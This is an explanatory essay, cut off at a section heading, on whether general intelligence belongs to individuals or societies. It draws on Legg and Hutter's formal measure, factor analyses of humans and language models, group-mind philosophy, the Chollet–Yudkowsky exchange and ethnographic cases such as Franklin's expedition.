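# Does general intelligence belong to individuals or to societies?

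## What does it mean to call an individual or a society generally intelligent?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, not just one. Psychologists have mostly measured it by testing people one at a time, and computer scientists have mostly defined it for a single machine with a single goal. Some researchers object that much of what a person can do, from long division to treating an infection, depends on knowledge, methods and values that a society holds and passes on. They argue that general intelligence therefore belongs to the society rather than to the individual. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the meanings of words, several of which have exact definitions.

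### Agents, environments and rewards

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including any other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the terms with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player calls zero, one or two heads before the coins settle. A correct call wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The call is the action, the way the coins fall is the observation, and the *reward* is the player's winnings, either a dollar or nothing.

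A *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's next action from its past observations and actions. "Always call one head" is a policy. It is the best policy if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time and each alternative only a quarter of the time. A more careful policy is to keep a tally and switch if the coins look biased. For example, if each coin lands heads more than two times in three, calling two heads is right more often than calling one.

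The *objective function* is the quantity that the agent's choices serve to maximise, whether by design or in effect. In the coin game it is the total money won, which depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every later round. The explorer trails by 36 to 90 after 100 rounds but leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time horizon by admitting only environments whose total reward over all time is at most 1, so that the timing of rewards in each environment determines how much early reward matters.

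In this set-up, the environment supplies the reward that defines the agent's goal, so a different goal means a different environment. That is harmless for a coin game, but it matters more when the agent is a group of people who want different things.

### General intelligence as a correlation and as an ability

The older sense of "general intelligence" is statistical. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. From many people's scores on many tests, a statistician can compute the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test batteries. He stresses that the term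 describes correlations between abilities and not simply their number. So *g* primarily describes a population and only secondarily a person. It could not be computed from one person's scores alone, because there would be no differences between people to correlate.

*g* may not correspond to anything inside a person. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways to interpret it. It could be like temperature, which causes the readings of different thermometers to correlate, or like an economic index, which summarises correlated figures but does not cause them. In the paper's own model, abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning help one another grow during development, without a common cause. If all these mutual influences are equally strong, the model implies the same pattern of correlations as a single common cause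 with an equal effect on every test. A general factor in the scores is therefore poor evidence for a general faculty in the head, and the same caution applies to *c*, the corresponding factor that psychologists have computed for groups.

Researchers now run this analysis on AI systems, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released up to December 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five core benchmarks, one component explained 90 per cent of the variation. He warns against reading too much into this. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, and developers train on overlapping text and tune their systems to known benchmarks, all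 of which raises the correlations. When he split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the figure was 92 per cent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The 64 per cent figure rests on only four models.

Legg and Hutter wanted a sense of the term that would apply to a single machine without any population around it. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, which makes it a poor yardstick for machines whose performance may differ by orders of magnitude and whose population changes with every new product. They went through the definitions that psychologists had proposed and distilled a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version, which they call universal intelligence, is

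Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short loop prints it, while a long random string is complex because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, even though a polynomial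 fits those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations should on average score higher, and giving simple environments more weight ensures that it does.

Under this definition Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has very little intelligence, because it scores close to the maximum in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A simple learner that only records which action was rewarded after which observation would outscore it, since such a learner can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter do not claim to know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program computes K for every environment. AIXI, the ideal agent that attains the highest possible score, is also uncomputable. Practical tests, such as the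 one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), only estimate Υ.

For example, if the sum includes only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Value in A (weight 1/2) | Value in B (weight 1/4) | Value in C (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
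| Pair that always uses its better member | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.725 |

The generalist never scores above 0.6 in any environment, but its weighted total, 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, is slightly higher than the specialist's. The pair takes the specialist's 1 in environment A and the generalist's 0.6 in the other two, for a total of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.725. A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of the two individuals. If the shortest description of B were one bit longer, its weight would drop to 1/8, the generalist would score 0.45, and the specialist would win. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference computer alters complexities by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines, but one bit is enough to matter in an example this size. The pair scores at least as high as either member whatever the weights are.

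That guarantee holds only if somebody or something recognises which environment the pair is in and always sends the right member. The pair's advantage over its members comes from this rule for choosing between them. If the two toss a coin at the start and the winner plays throughout, the expected score is 0.5125, which is worse than the generalist would do alone. If they always pick the wrong member, it is 0.3.

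In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig reviews Steiner's 1966 classification of group tasks. The pair's method fits a *disjunctive* task, in which members work separately and the group adopts the best result. In a *compensatory* task the group combines individual judgements, for instance by averaging estimates or by majority vote. In a *complementary* task it divides the labour, as an orchestra or a research team does. If a pair divided the labour within one environment, it might earn more there than either member could, and its row in the table would then no longer be just the better of the two rows above it.

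The formula does not depend on how many bodies produce the policy. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings, and *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) discusses a related universal test for any kind of agent, "including hybrids and communities". But anyone who wants to score a pair or a nation must first settle some questions.

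The answer depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundary. If it includes both the generalist and the specialist, their conversation counts as internal processing, but if it includes only the generalist, the specialist is part of the environment, much like a reference book. Commenting on a definition that ties intelligence to success within a culture, Legg and Hutter remark that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. Someone who attributes intelligence to societies will want to draw the boundary elsewhere. *Where to find the mind* (2010) proposes using evidence to decide, by looking for stable patterns of cognitive activity, which may extend over several people and their tools, and treating whatever the pattern covers as the unit.

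The group must also act through a single channel, just as two people who consult over a chessboard still have to make one move. It must also receive a single reward. If the specialist and the generalist collect separate rewards, there are two sums, and the formula has no rule for adding them.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose an elderly couple are telling a friend about a holiday. One cannot remember the hotel's name until the other mentions the broken lift. This example could be used to support three quite different claims about society and intelligence.

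The *causal claim* is that society produces the intelligence of individuals. The husband speaks, counts and tells stories as he does because other people taught him. Hardly anyone would deny this claim, and it is compatible with psychologists' usual view that intelligence belongs to the individual.

According to the *manifestation claim*, individuals have some abilities that show only when they belong to the right kind of group. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson named this the social manifestation thesis. In *Group-Level Cognition*, Wilson (2001) distinguished it from the idea that groups have a psychology of their own and complained that contemporary work confused the two. The thesis is still about individuals, since it is the husband who remembers. But the group partly constitutes the mental activity, as Wilson explains in *Group-level Cognizing, Collaborative Remembering, and Individuals*,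 and is more than a trigger or background condition. A rough way to distinguish this from the causal claim is to ask whether the ability remains without the other people. A pupil whose teacher has died can still do long division, but if the husband's recall really exists only in the conversation, he loses it when his wife leaves.

The *group claim* is that the group itself is intelligent, so in the couple's case, the couple itself remembers. Wilson calls the strong form of this claim the group mind hypothesis, which says that groups can have minds in something like the way individual organisms do. Its supporters often count the founders of sociology and anthropology as fellow supporters, but Wilson thinks much of that older literature is more plausibly about what individuals can do in groups.

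Ludwig argues against the strong form. One example he examines, from Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, is the paths that people wear into the lawns between university buildings. Each walker compromises between the shortest line and the grass that others have already flattened. Under the right conditions, the resulting network comes close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings, which is a hard mathematical problem that none of the walkers was trying to solve. The argument is that we would call it thinking if a person solved this problem, so the group was thinking. Ludwig replies that "the walkers solved it" requires only that many agents contributed to an outcome. It does not require the group to be an additional agent, even when no member could have done the task alone. He thinks real group cognition requires states that belong to the group and are about something in their own right,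 not just states that an observer finds it convenient to describe that way.

*Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) takes the other side. It examines cooperation and conflict among Wikipedia editors and argues that a sensible mathematical theory of such large social phenomena has to refer to what the group believes and values, in terms that do not reduce to its members' beliefs and values. Ludwig could grant that such a theory predicts well and still deny that anything in it is a belief. But as Wilson notes, the main reason for crediting individuals with mental states is also explanatory, since we cannot make systematic sense of what people do without them. A critic of group minds who accepts this reason for individuals has to explain why it is not good enough for groups, and one who rejects it for both loses the main ground for crediting individuals with mental states. The Wikipedia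 argument would still have to show that the group-level terms are indispensable, not just convenient.

One can accept a weaker claim about group intelligence without taking sides on whether groups have minds. Legg and Hutter's measure scores performance and doesn't require mental states, so the pair in the toy case can score 0.725 without having a mind of its own. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) cites Malone and Bernstein's similar definition of collective intelligence as "groups of individuals acting collectively in ways that seem intelligent". Test results for groups can support a claim about what groups achieve, but they do little to settle whether a group believes or remembers anything.

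### Who has the intelligence, and who sits the test

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by their assumptions and found two kinds of individualism. *Ontological individualism* is the view that intelligence belongs to single people or single systems. *Methodological individualism* is the practice of measuring an agent's intelligence while it works alone.

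*A Definition of AGI* (2025) is individualist in both respects. It measures an AI system against the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, using the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and scores it from 0 to 100 per cent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejects ontological individualism. He treats firms, work teams, gossip networks and whole countries as ways of increasing intelligence, and he compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as with a single human. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) applies the idea experimentally, with a framework for testing groups of artificial agents as groups.

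One can also keep the ontological kind and drop the methodological one, as when a tester seats a single player at a poker table and scores only that player. This is the natural position for anyone who accepts the manifestation claim, since a solitary test would miss the abilities in question. The drawback is that the score now depends on the other participants. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* gives the extreme example that doing well among bacteria or sea sponges would tell us little about social intelligence as we know it.

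Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the choice between these options is partly a choice of values. In their view, "intelligent" both describes and praises, like "healthy", and a field that aims to rival one human mind will probably build different machines from a field that aims to rival a community. They do not say which aim is better, but they suggest that many unexpected harms from AI systems arise because developers evaluated them on tasks removed from their social setting. If this is true, it is a practical reason to worry about methodological individualism, whatever one thinks about group minds.

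Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as skill in reaching goals and takes the goals as given. If working out which goals are worth having is part of intelligence, then their measure, Υ, omits that part. The omission may be more serious for societies than for individuals, because arguing about what to value is a large part of what societies do.

### Teams and societies

A group can score well without being a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) list four properties that a population of AI agents must have to count as a society, and they argue for each using a case that lacks it.

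Lee and colleagues distinguish a society from a coordinated team by a property they call *individualised objectives*, which requires that an agent be able to pursue its objective when it conflicts with everyone else's. A system for writing software in which one agent plans, another executes and another reviews lacks this property. The agents have different jobs, but every job serves the common product, and the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. Agents can meet the requirement even if their objectives are identical in content. Traders in a market may all want profit, but each pursues its own and will do so at the expense of the others or of the market.

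*Rules and governance* means shared constraints on what members may do and see, with some way to settle disputes. Agents that meet by chance across the open internet, each doing a task for its user, lack this. *Autonomy* means that the agents make their own decisions. Trading programs on a stock exchange have rival objectives and strict rules, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues regard them as a society of the firms that run them. *Scale and complexity* requires a large population whose members keep affecting one another over time. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots serve billions of users but don't meet this criterion, because they form no lasting relations with each other.

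Lee and colleagues conclude that no valid society of AI agents exists yet. The nearest candidate they discuss is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It has enough agents and sustained interaction, but the public record is not enough to determine how much of the activity the agents decide on and how much their users prompt, or whether the agents have stable objectives. The conclusion depends on the thresholds chosen, and two of the properties have no clear threshold. Lee and colleagues give no minimum population, and it is easier to distinguish executing a strategy from reasoning about one in a simple trading program than in a language model with detailed instructions. Individualised objectives are the main criterion for distinguishing a society from a team, and this criterion applies equally to human groups.

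It also makes societies awkward to score. The software team suits Legg and Hutter's formula well because it has an obvious boundary, acts by producing code, and has a single reward, which is whether the code works. A population whose members each have their own objective has as many rewards as members, so Υ has no value for it until someone decides whose reward counts or how to combine the rewards.

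## Why do some researchers attribute general intelligence to societies?

Although societies are awkward to score, several researchers attribute general intelligence to them because of where people get their abilities. As a numbered argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A person without access to what other people know is far from being a general problem-solver.
2. People become general problem-solvers by drawing on knowledge, methods of search and values that a society holds and improves.
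3. The entity that holds and improves these resources is the *bearer* of the resulting intelligence, meaning the entity to which we should attribute it.
4. Therefore, the bearer of general intelligence is the society.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that evidence about human culture can support or undermine. Premise 3 is a rule for assigning credit, which such evidence cannot establish. Researchers who argue this way seldom state this rule explicitly.

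### What a society supplies

Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describe the resources in premise 2 fairly exactly. They imagine a learner with almost no built-in assumptions about its surroundings, which could learn to do well anywhere given enough time but would be too slow to be practical. To interpret an image by searching directly through descriptions millions of bits long, it would face far more than 10^100000 alternatives. It would probably have to repeat the whole of evolution before it became efficient in our world. To be useful sooner, it needs what they call a cognitive bias, which consists of prior information about what the world is usually like and heuristics that shorten its searches.

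They write that society accumulates much of this bias in forms such as science and ethics. Agents can pass each other parts of their models of the world, their policies and even their value functions, which estimate how good or bad a situation is. For example, when a medical student learns that fever with a stiff neck may mean meningitis, she benefits from a search that she could never repeat on her own patients.

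Values may be the hardest of these resources for an agent to acquire alone. Suppose an agent's only goal is to survive, and its value function has just two states, alive and dead. The agent can't learn from its own experience which actions lead to death, because it has never been dead. Potapov and colleagues conclude that only the evolution of many agents could optimise such a function. Pain, pleasure and the emotions are rougher guides that help a single agent stay alive. Potapov and colleagues also think that an unbiased agent could eventually learn to acquire knowledge from the society around it, but they are less sure that it could acquire values this way.

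All this supports premises 1 and 2, but Potapov and colleagues don't go on to attribute general intelligence to societies. They aim to design a single agent that is ready from the start to learn from others, and they treat the agent that learns as the intelligent one.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call human intelligence "already a collective property, not an individual one". An "intelligence explosion" usually means a machine that repeatedly improves its own design. Evans and colleagues also apply the term to earlier leaps in intelligence, and claim that each one created a new social unit of cognition without upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members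 could. As an example, they describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system that "was functionally more intelligent than he was", since he did not understand what it did for the wider economy.

One of their historical cases fits the claim badly. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. But that hypothesis links larger groups to larger brains, which are an improvement in individuals. The scribe is a better example, though not of general intelligence. Even if the accounting system managed grain better than the scribe could, it was as narrow as the chess computer Deep Blue. Generality would have to come from the whole city, including its courts, temples, workshops and granaries.

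In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. They support this with an analogy to major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular bodies to human culture. However, multicellular bodies are a better precedent for teams than for societies, because a body's cells share nearly all their genes and mostly reproduce only through the body, which gives them something close to a single interest. Citizens don't have such a unified interest, and neither would AI agents with their own objectives.

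Bostrom's version doesn't depend on premise 3. In *Superintelligence*, he defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. His other two forms of superintelligence are a mind that works much faster than ours and a mind that is better in quality. He attributes intelligence to groups because of what they achieve, so he can attribute it to individuals on the same grounds. He expects collectives to do best on problems that divide into parts which members can solve and check separately. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that humanity's combined intellectual capability seems difficult or impossible to measure.

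### Chollet and Yudkowsky on civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known case for attributing intelligence to civilisation in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

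Chollet wrote that our brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", and that our problem-solving abilities lie mainly in external, collective tools. He pointed to children who grow up without human company and never acquire human language. He added that gifted people 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He inferred that no single AI will design a better AI by itself, because building one takes a civilisation.

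Chollet is hard to cite in support of the claim that societies have *general* intelligence, because he denied that general intelligence exists. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The fixed predictor does well with one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule adapts to any bias. A human predictor does better still, and also notices when heads and tails alternate. None of them would beat chance if every possible sequence were equally likely, but our world is full of regularities, which make some predictors more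 general than others. The example shows that the concept of general intelligence makes sense for one agent, but not how much of it one person has.

His answer to the argument from isolated children bears directly on premise 3. The human visual cortex needs visual input in childhood to develop properly, but this doesn't mean that the instructions for seeing are stored in the light. A species that always grows up in certain conditions tends to evolve genes that work only in those conditions. Children might likewise need company for their reasoning to develop, even if very little of that reasoning comes from other people. I think this succeeds against Chollet's use of isolated children, but it doesn't work equally well for everything people learn. The method for making penicillin, for example, comes from outside the person who learns it, since nobody is born with a dormant ability to make penicillin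 that conversation switches on.

Yudkowsky's strongest example is the game of Go. Human knowledge of Go is spread across a vast record of past games and a community of living masters, and he thinks no individual could reinvent it alone and beat professionals. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did this in three days by playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes replace what a society has accumulated. An obvious reply is that Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and games that are quick and harmless to play, whereas a medical trial takes years and may harm patients. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this objection and saw no sharp line between Go and general reasoning, arguing that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play". But in that comparison civilisation does the learning, which is close to what Chollet claimed.

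Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the general-purpose large language models that came later learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Evans and colleagues describe them as accumulated culture made "computationally active". This supports premise 2, since the machines also draw on what a society has built up, but it makes premise 3 harder to use. Once training has copied much of a society's knowledge into one model, the society is no longer the only holder of that knowledge, and a rule that attributes intelligence to the holder might attribute it to the model too.

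Yudkowsky also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. He took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. The match is a good reason not to assume a crowd is cleverer than its best member. However, a chess position is hard to divide among several people, so the match is a poor test of the tasks Bostrom expects groups to do well. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players. Since both sides used the same accumulated knowledge, the result is better evidence about how to organise the use of that knowledge than about whether it belongs to individuals or societies.

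Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less than their exchange suggests about whether a group can be intelligent. Yudkowsky said he didn't see what the word "individual" added to Chollet's description of his view. To him, it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as its behaviour looks coherent and goal-directed from outside. So he could accept that a group can be intelligent, but he rejected the inference that only a civilisation could have so much intelligence. His condition of coherence is easy for a team with one goal to meet, but much harder for a society as Lee and colleagues define it, because each member pursues their own goal.

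### From "depends on" to "belongs to"

An ability can depend on something without belonging to it. For example, people depend on plants for oxygen, but the ability to breathe still belongs to people. So the conclusion does not follow from premises 1 and 2 without premise 3 or a substitute.

Premise 3 would be false if it were only about storing resources, because a medical library holds more knowledge about infections than any doctor but can't treat one. The requirement that the bearer also *improve* the resources excludes the library. But it still seems to count natural selection as intelligent, since natural selection produced the eye and refined it over millions of years. Some people accept that evolution is intelligent, but anyone who doesn't needs a stricter rule.

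A more plausible rule is that the bearer is whatever uses the resources to choose actions and reach goals. This fits Legg and Hutter's definition and excludes the library. But the argument then needs a further premise, that a society acts on its knowledge, methods and values, because premise 2 is only that it holds and improves them. A parent who looks up the right dose of a medicine acts as an individual, but when a hospital changes its treatment protocol, it is reasonable to say that the hospital acts. Evans and colleagues similarly observe that a corporation or state has a single legal standing and acts in ways that no member fully controls. But these are organisations within a society, and they often work against each other, so it is much less clear what a whole society does as one agent.

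Even where a group does act, the philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that a group mind would explain anything. In *Minding One's Cognitive Systems* (2005), he argued that the members' mental states, together with what they say and write to one another, already explain what the group does. In the Sumerian case, the scribes' training, the tablets and the orders they received would explain the accounts, and a further belief held by the granary would add nothing to the explanation.

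A common reply is that this reasoning would rule out individual minds too, since neurons account for what people do. But neurons have no beliefs, so attributing a belief to a person adds something to the neural account, whereas a group's supposed belief may just restate its members' beliefs. A better reply is that some patterns persist while a group's members change. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Describing the particular people in the room would not explain why the court still reaches similar decisions after they have all retired. I find this a persuasive case for describing the court as a unit with its own policy, but it doesn't show that the court believes anything. Rupert's objection is therefore stronger against group minds than against group intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

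Wilson's social manifestation thesis poses a different problem for the argument, because someone who holds it can accept premises 1 and 2. A surgeon can transplant a heart only with a team, a hospital and decades of recorded technique. On Wilson's view, this could be an ability that she has as a member of the group, and it would not follow that the group thinks. Evidence that people do better with others' help therefore fits both his view and group intelligence. Defenders of group intelligence need an ability that no member has, even in company. The Sumerian system may not be an example, because although the scribe did not understand its economic function, perhaps nothing else did either. The separate choices of Ludwig's walkers produced an efficient network of paths, so a useful result doesn't guarantee that anything understood the problem.

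One can also accept most of the facts but describe them in different words. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) reserves "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and uses "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artefacts. In these terms, a society adds mostly techne, though the wording doesn't change what the surgeon can do with her team or without it.

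### How individuals and groups affect each other's intelligence

*Socially-Minded Intelligence* takes a middle position, in which individuals and groups can both be intelligent, each with respect to its own goals. It counts a group as an agent to the extent that its members share higher-level goals and act collectively. Individuals and groups can also raise or lower each other's intelligence.

The paper's main example is a group of strangers stranded on an island after a plane crash. Suppose your main goal is to get home. A high IQ and a cohesive group would both help, but the paper emphasises the ability to switch between acting alone, in a subgroup and as part of the whole group. If the others decide to stay for ever, you can leave them and build a raft. This flexibility also helps the group, because it can split into foraging and exploring parties and its members can challenge a bad decision.

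An individual's goals can easily differ from the group's. Suppose a researcher wants to be the first author of highly cited papers. One laboratory is cohesive but shares first authorship evenly, while another is fragmented and less effective but would let her be first author more often. The second laboratory may suit her better. Neither an account that attributes all the intelligence to the group nor a test of the researcher alone would capture this.

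To measure the effect on an individual, the paper proposes a formula:

individual score = A × Σ (S × G)

A is the person's ability to perceive, think and act with others, from 0 to 1. For each other person present, S is the degree of shared social identity, also from 0 to 1. G is the alignment of their goals with hers, from −1 for completely opposed to 1 for fully aligned. The sum Σ runs over everyone else who is present. In one of the paper's worked examples, a person with A = 0.7 is among five others:

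| Other person | Shared identity (S) | Goal alignment (G) | Contribution (S × G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.21 |
| Fifth | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.07, so her score is 0.7 × −0.07 = −0.049. On balance, the people around her slightly hinder her goals. If the third and fourth people left, her score would rise to 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.322, although she would not have changed. Alone, she would score 0 however clever she was, because the formula measures what other people add, not everything she can do.

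The fifth row shows a weakness in the formula. This person's goals are almost completely opposed to hers, but he has no effect on her score because the formula counts other people's influence only through identification, and the two share no social identity. Yet a stranger on the island who wanted everyone to stay could sink her raft.

To score a group, the paper multiplies each member's ability by how strongly the member identifies with the group and by how closely the group's goals align with those of the member's currently most active identity, then averages the products. In one example with two members, the score is (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3)/2, or about 0.15. A new member whose product is below the current average therefore lowers the group's score, whereas an individual's score can keep rising with every ally she gains. The group formula also requires a group goal, so it works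 for castaways who have agreed to build a raft but gives no result for a society without a common goal.

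## How much of human problem-solving depends on what others know?

If people become general problem-solvers by drawing on what their society knows, young children should be unusually good at learning from others before they are at much else. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Each participant worked individually with an experimenter on the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward when its hiding place moves, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a puzzle.

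| Average proportion correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Across the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 0.68. On the social tasks, the children averaged 0.74 and the chimpanzees 0.36. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans did not simply evolve a better all-purpose brain, because that should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. They proposed that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from one another, and that children use these to learn their other skills.

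The tie on the physical tasks depends heavily on one tool-use task. The children beat the chimpanzees on the other three causality tasks, for example by 0.85 to 0.61 at using a noise to locate a reward. But they scored only 0.23 to the chimpanzees' 0.74 at pulling in a reward with a stick, which each participant attempted only once. Without that task, the children's causality average would be 0.80 and the chimpanzees' 0.63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning task, and shrinks from 0.38 to 0.20 without it, though the children stay well ahead.

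The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study examines which human abilities develop first and doesn't show how adults of the two species compare. It gives only indirect support to the causal claim that society produces the intelligence of individuals. Each participant earned their score alone, and a talent for learning from others still belongs to the individual learner. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but they did not test this.

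### What explorers could not work out

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one harsh habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region hunted seals at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust, covered most of it with snow and tethered a bit of down over the gap. Then he waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon, five layers of footwear, a snow house and a lamp that burned seal fat, each of which took its own skills to make.

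In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island. His expedition was the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. All his men died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

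Boyd and colleagues treat such cases as natural experiments, but the two expeditions differed in size as well as in what they learned. Franklin had over 120 men to feed, while Amundsen had a crew of six, and a small party can live on land that would not support a hundred people.

Group size is a less likely explanation for the deaths of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian outback in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people processed before eating. According to the course notes *Does Culture Evolve?*, they seem to have died of beriberi, a lack of vitamin B1. Yet Wills wrote in his last journal entry that, as far as appetite was concerned, nardoo gave him "the greatest satisfaction". Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, can also seem safe when it isn't. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*,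 amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time. A cook who skipped some of the traditional leaching and toasting would notice nothing wrong, so custom would guide her better than her own experience.

The clearest case is the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who already lived well in their habitat when an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards, the group had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no fishing spears of the kind that other Inuit used, although the local streams were full of fish. They remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they took up the tools at once. According to Boyd and colleagues, the population shrank while the tools were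 missing and grew again afterwards.

The cases of the Polar Inuit and the explorers both support the causal claim. Once Amundsen had learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, he could do it without them. The Polar Inuit case also makes it harder to attribute the intelligence to the society that holds the knowledge. The society survived the epidemic but lost the knowledge, because the particular people who had it died, and the survivors could not work it out again together.

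### Why copying is not enough

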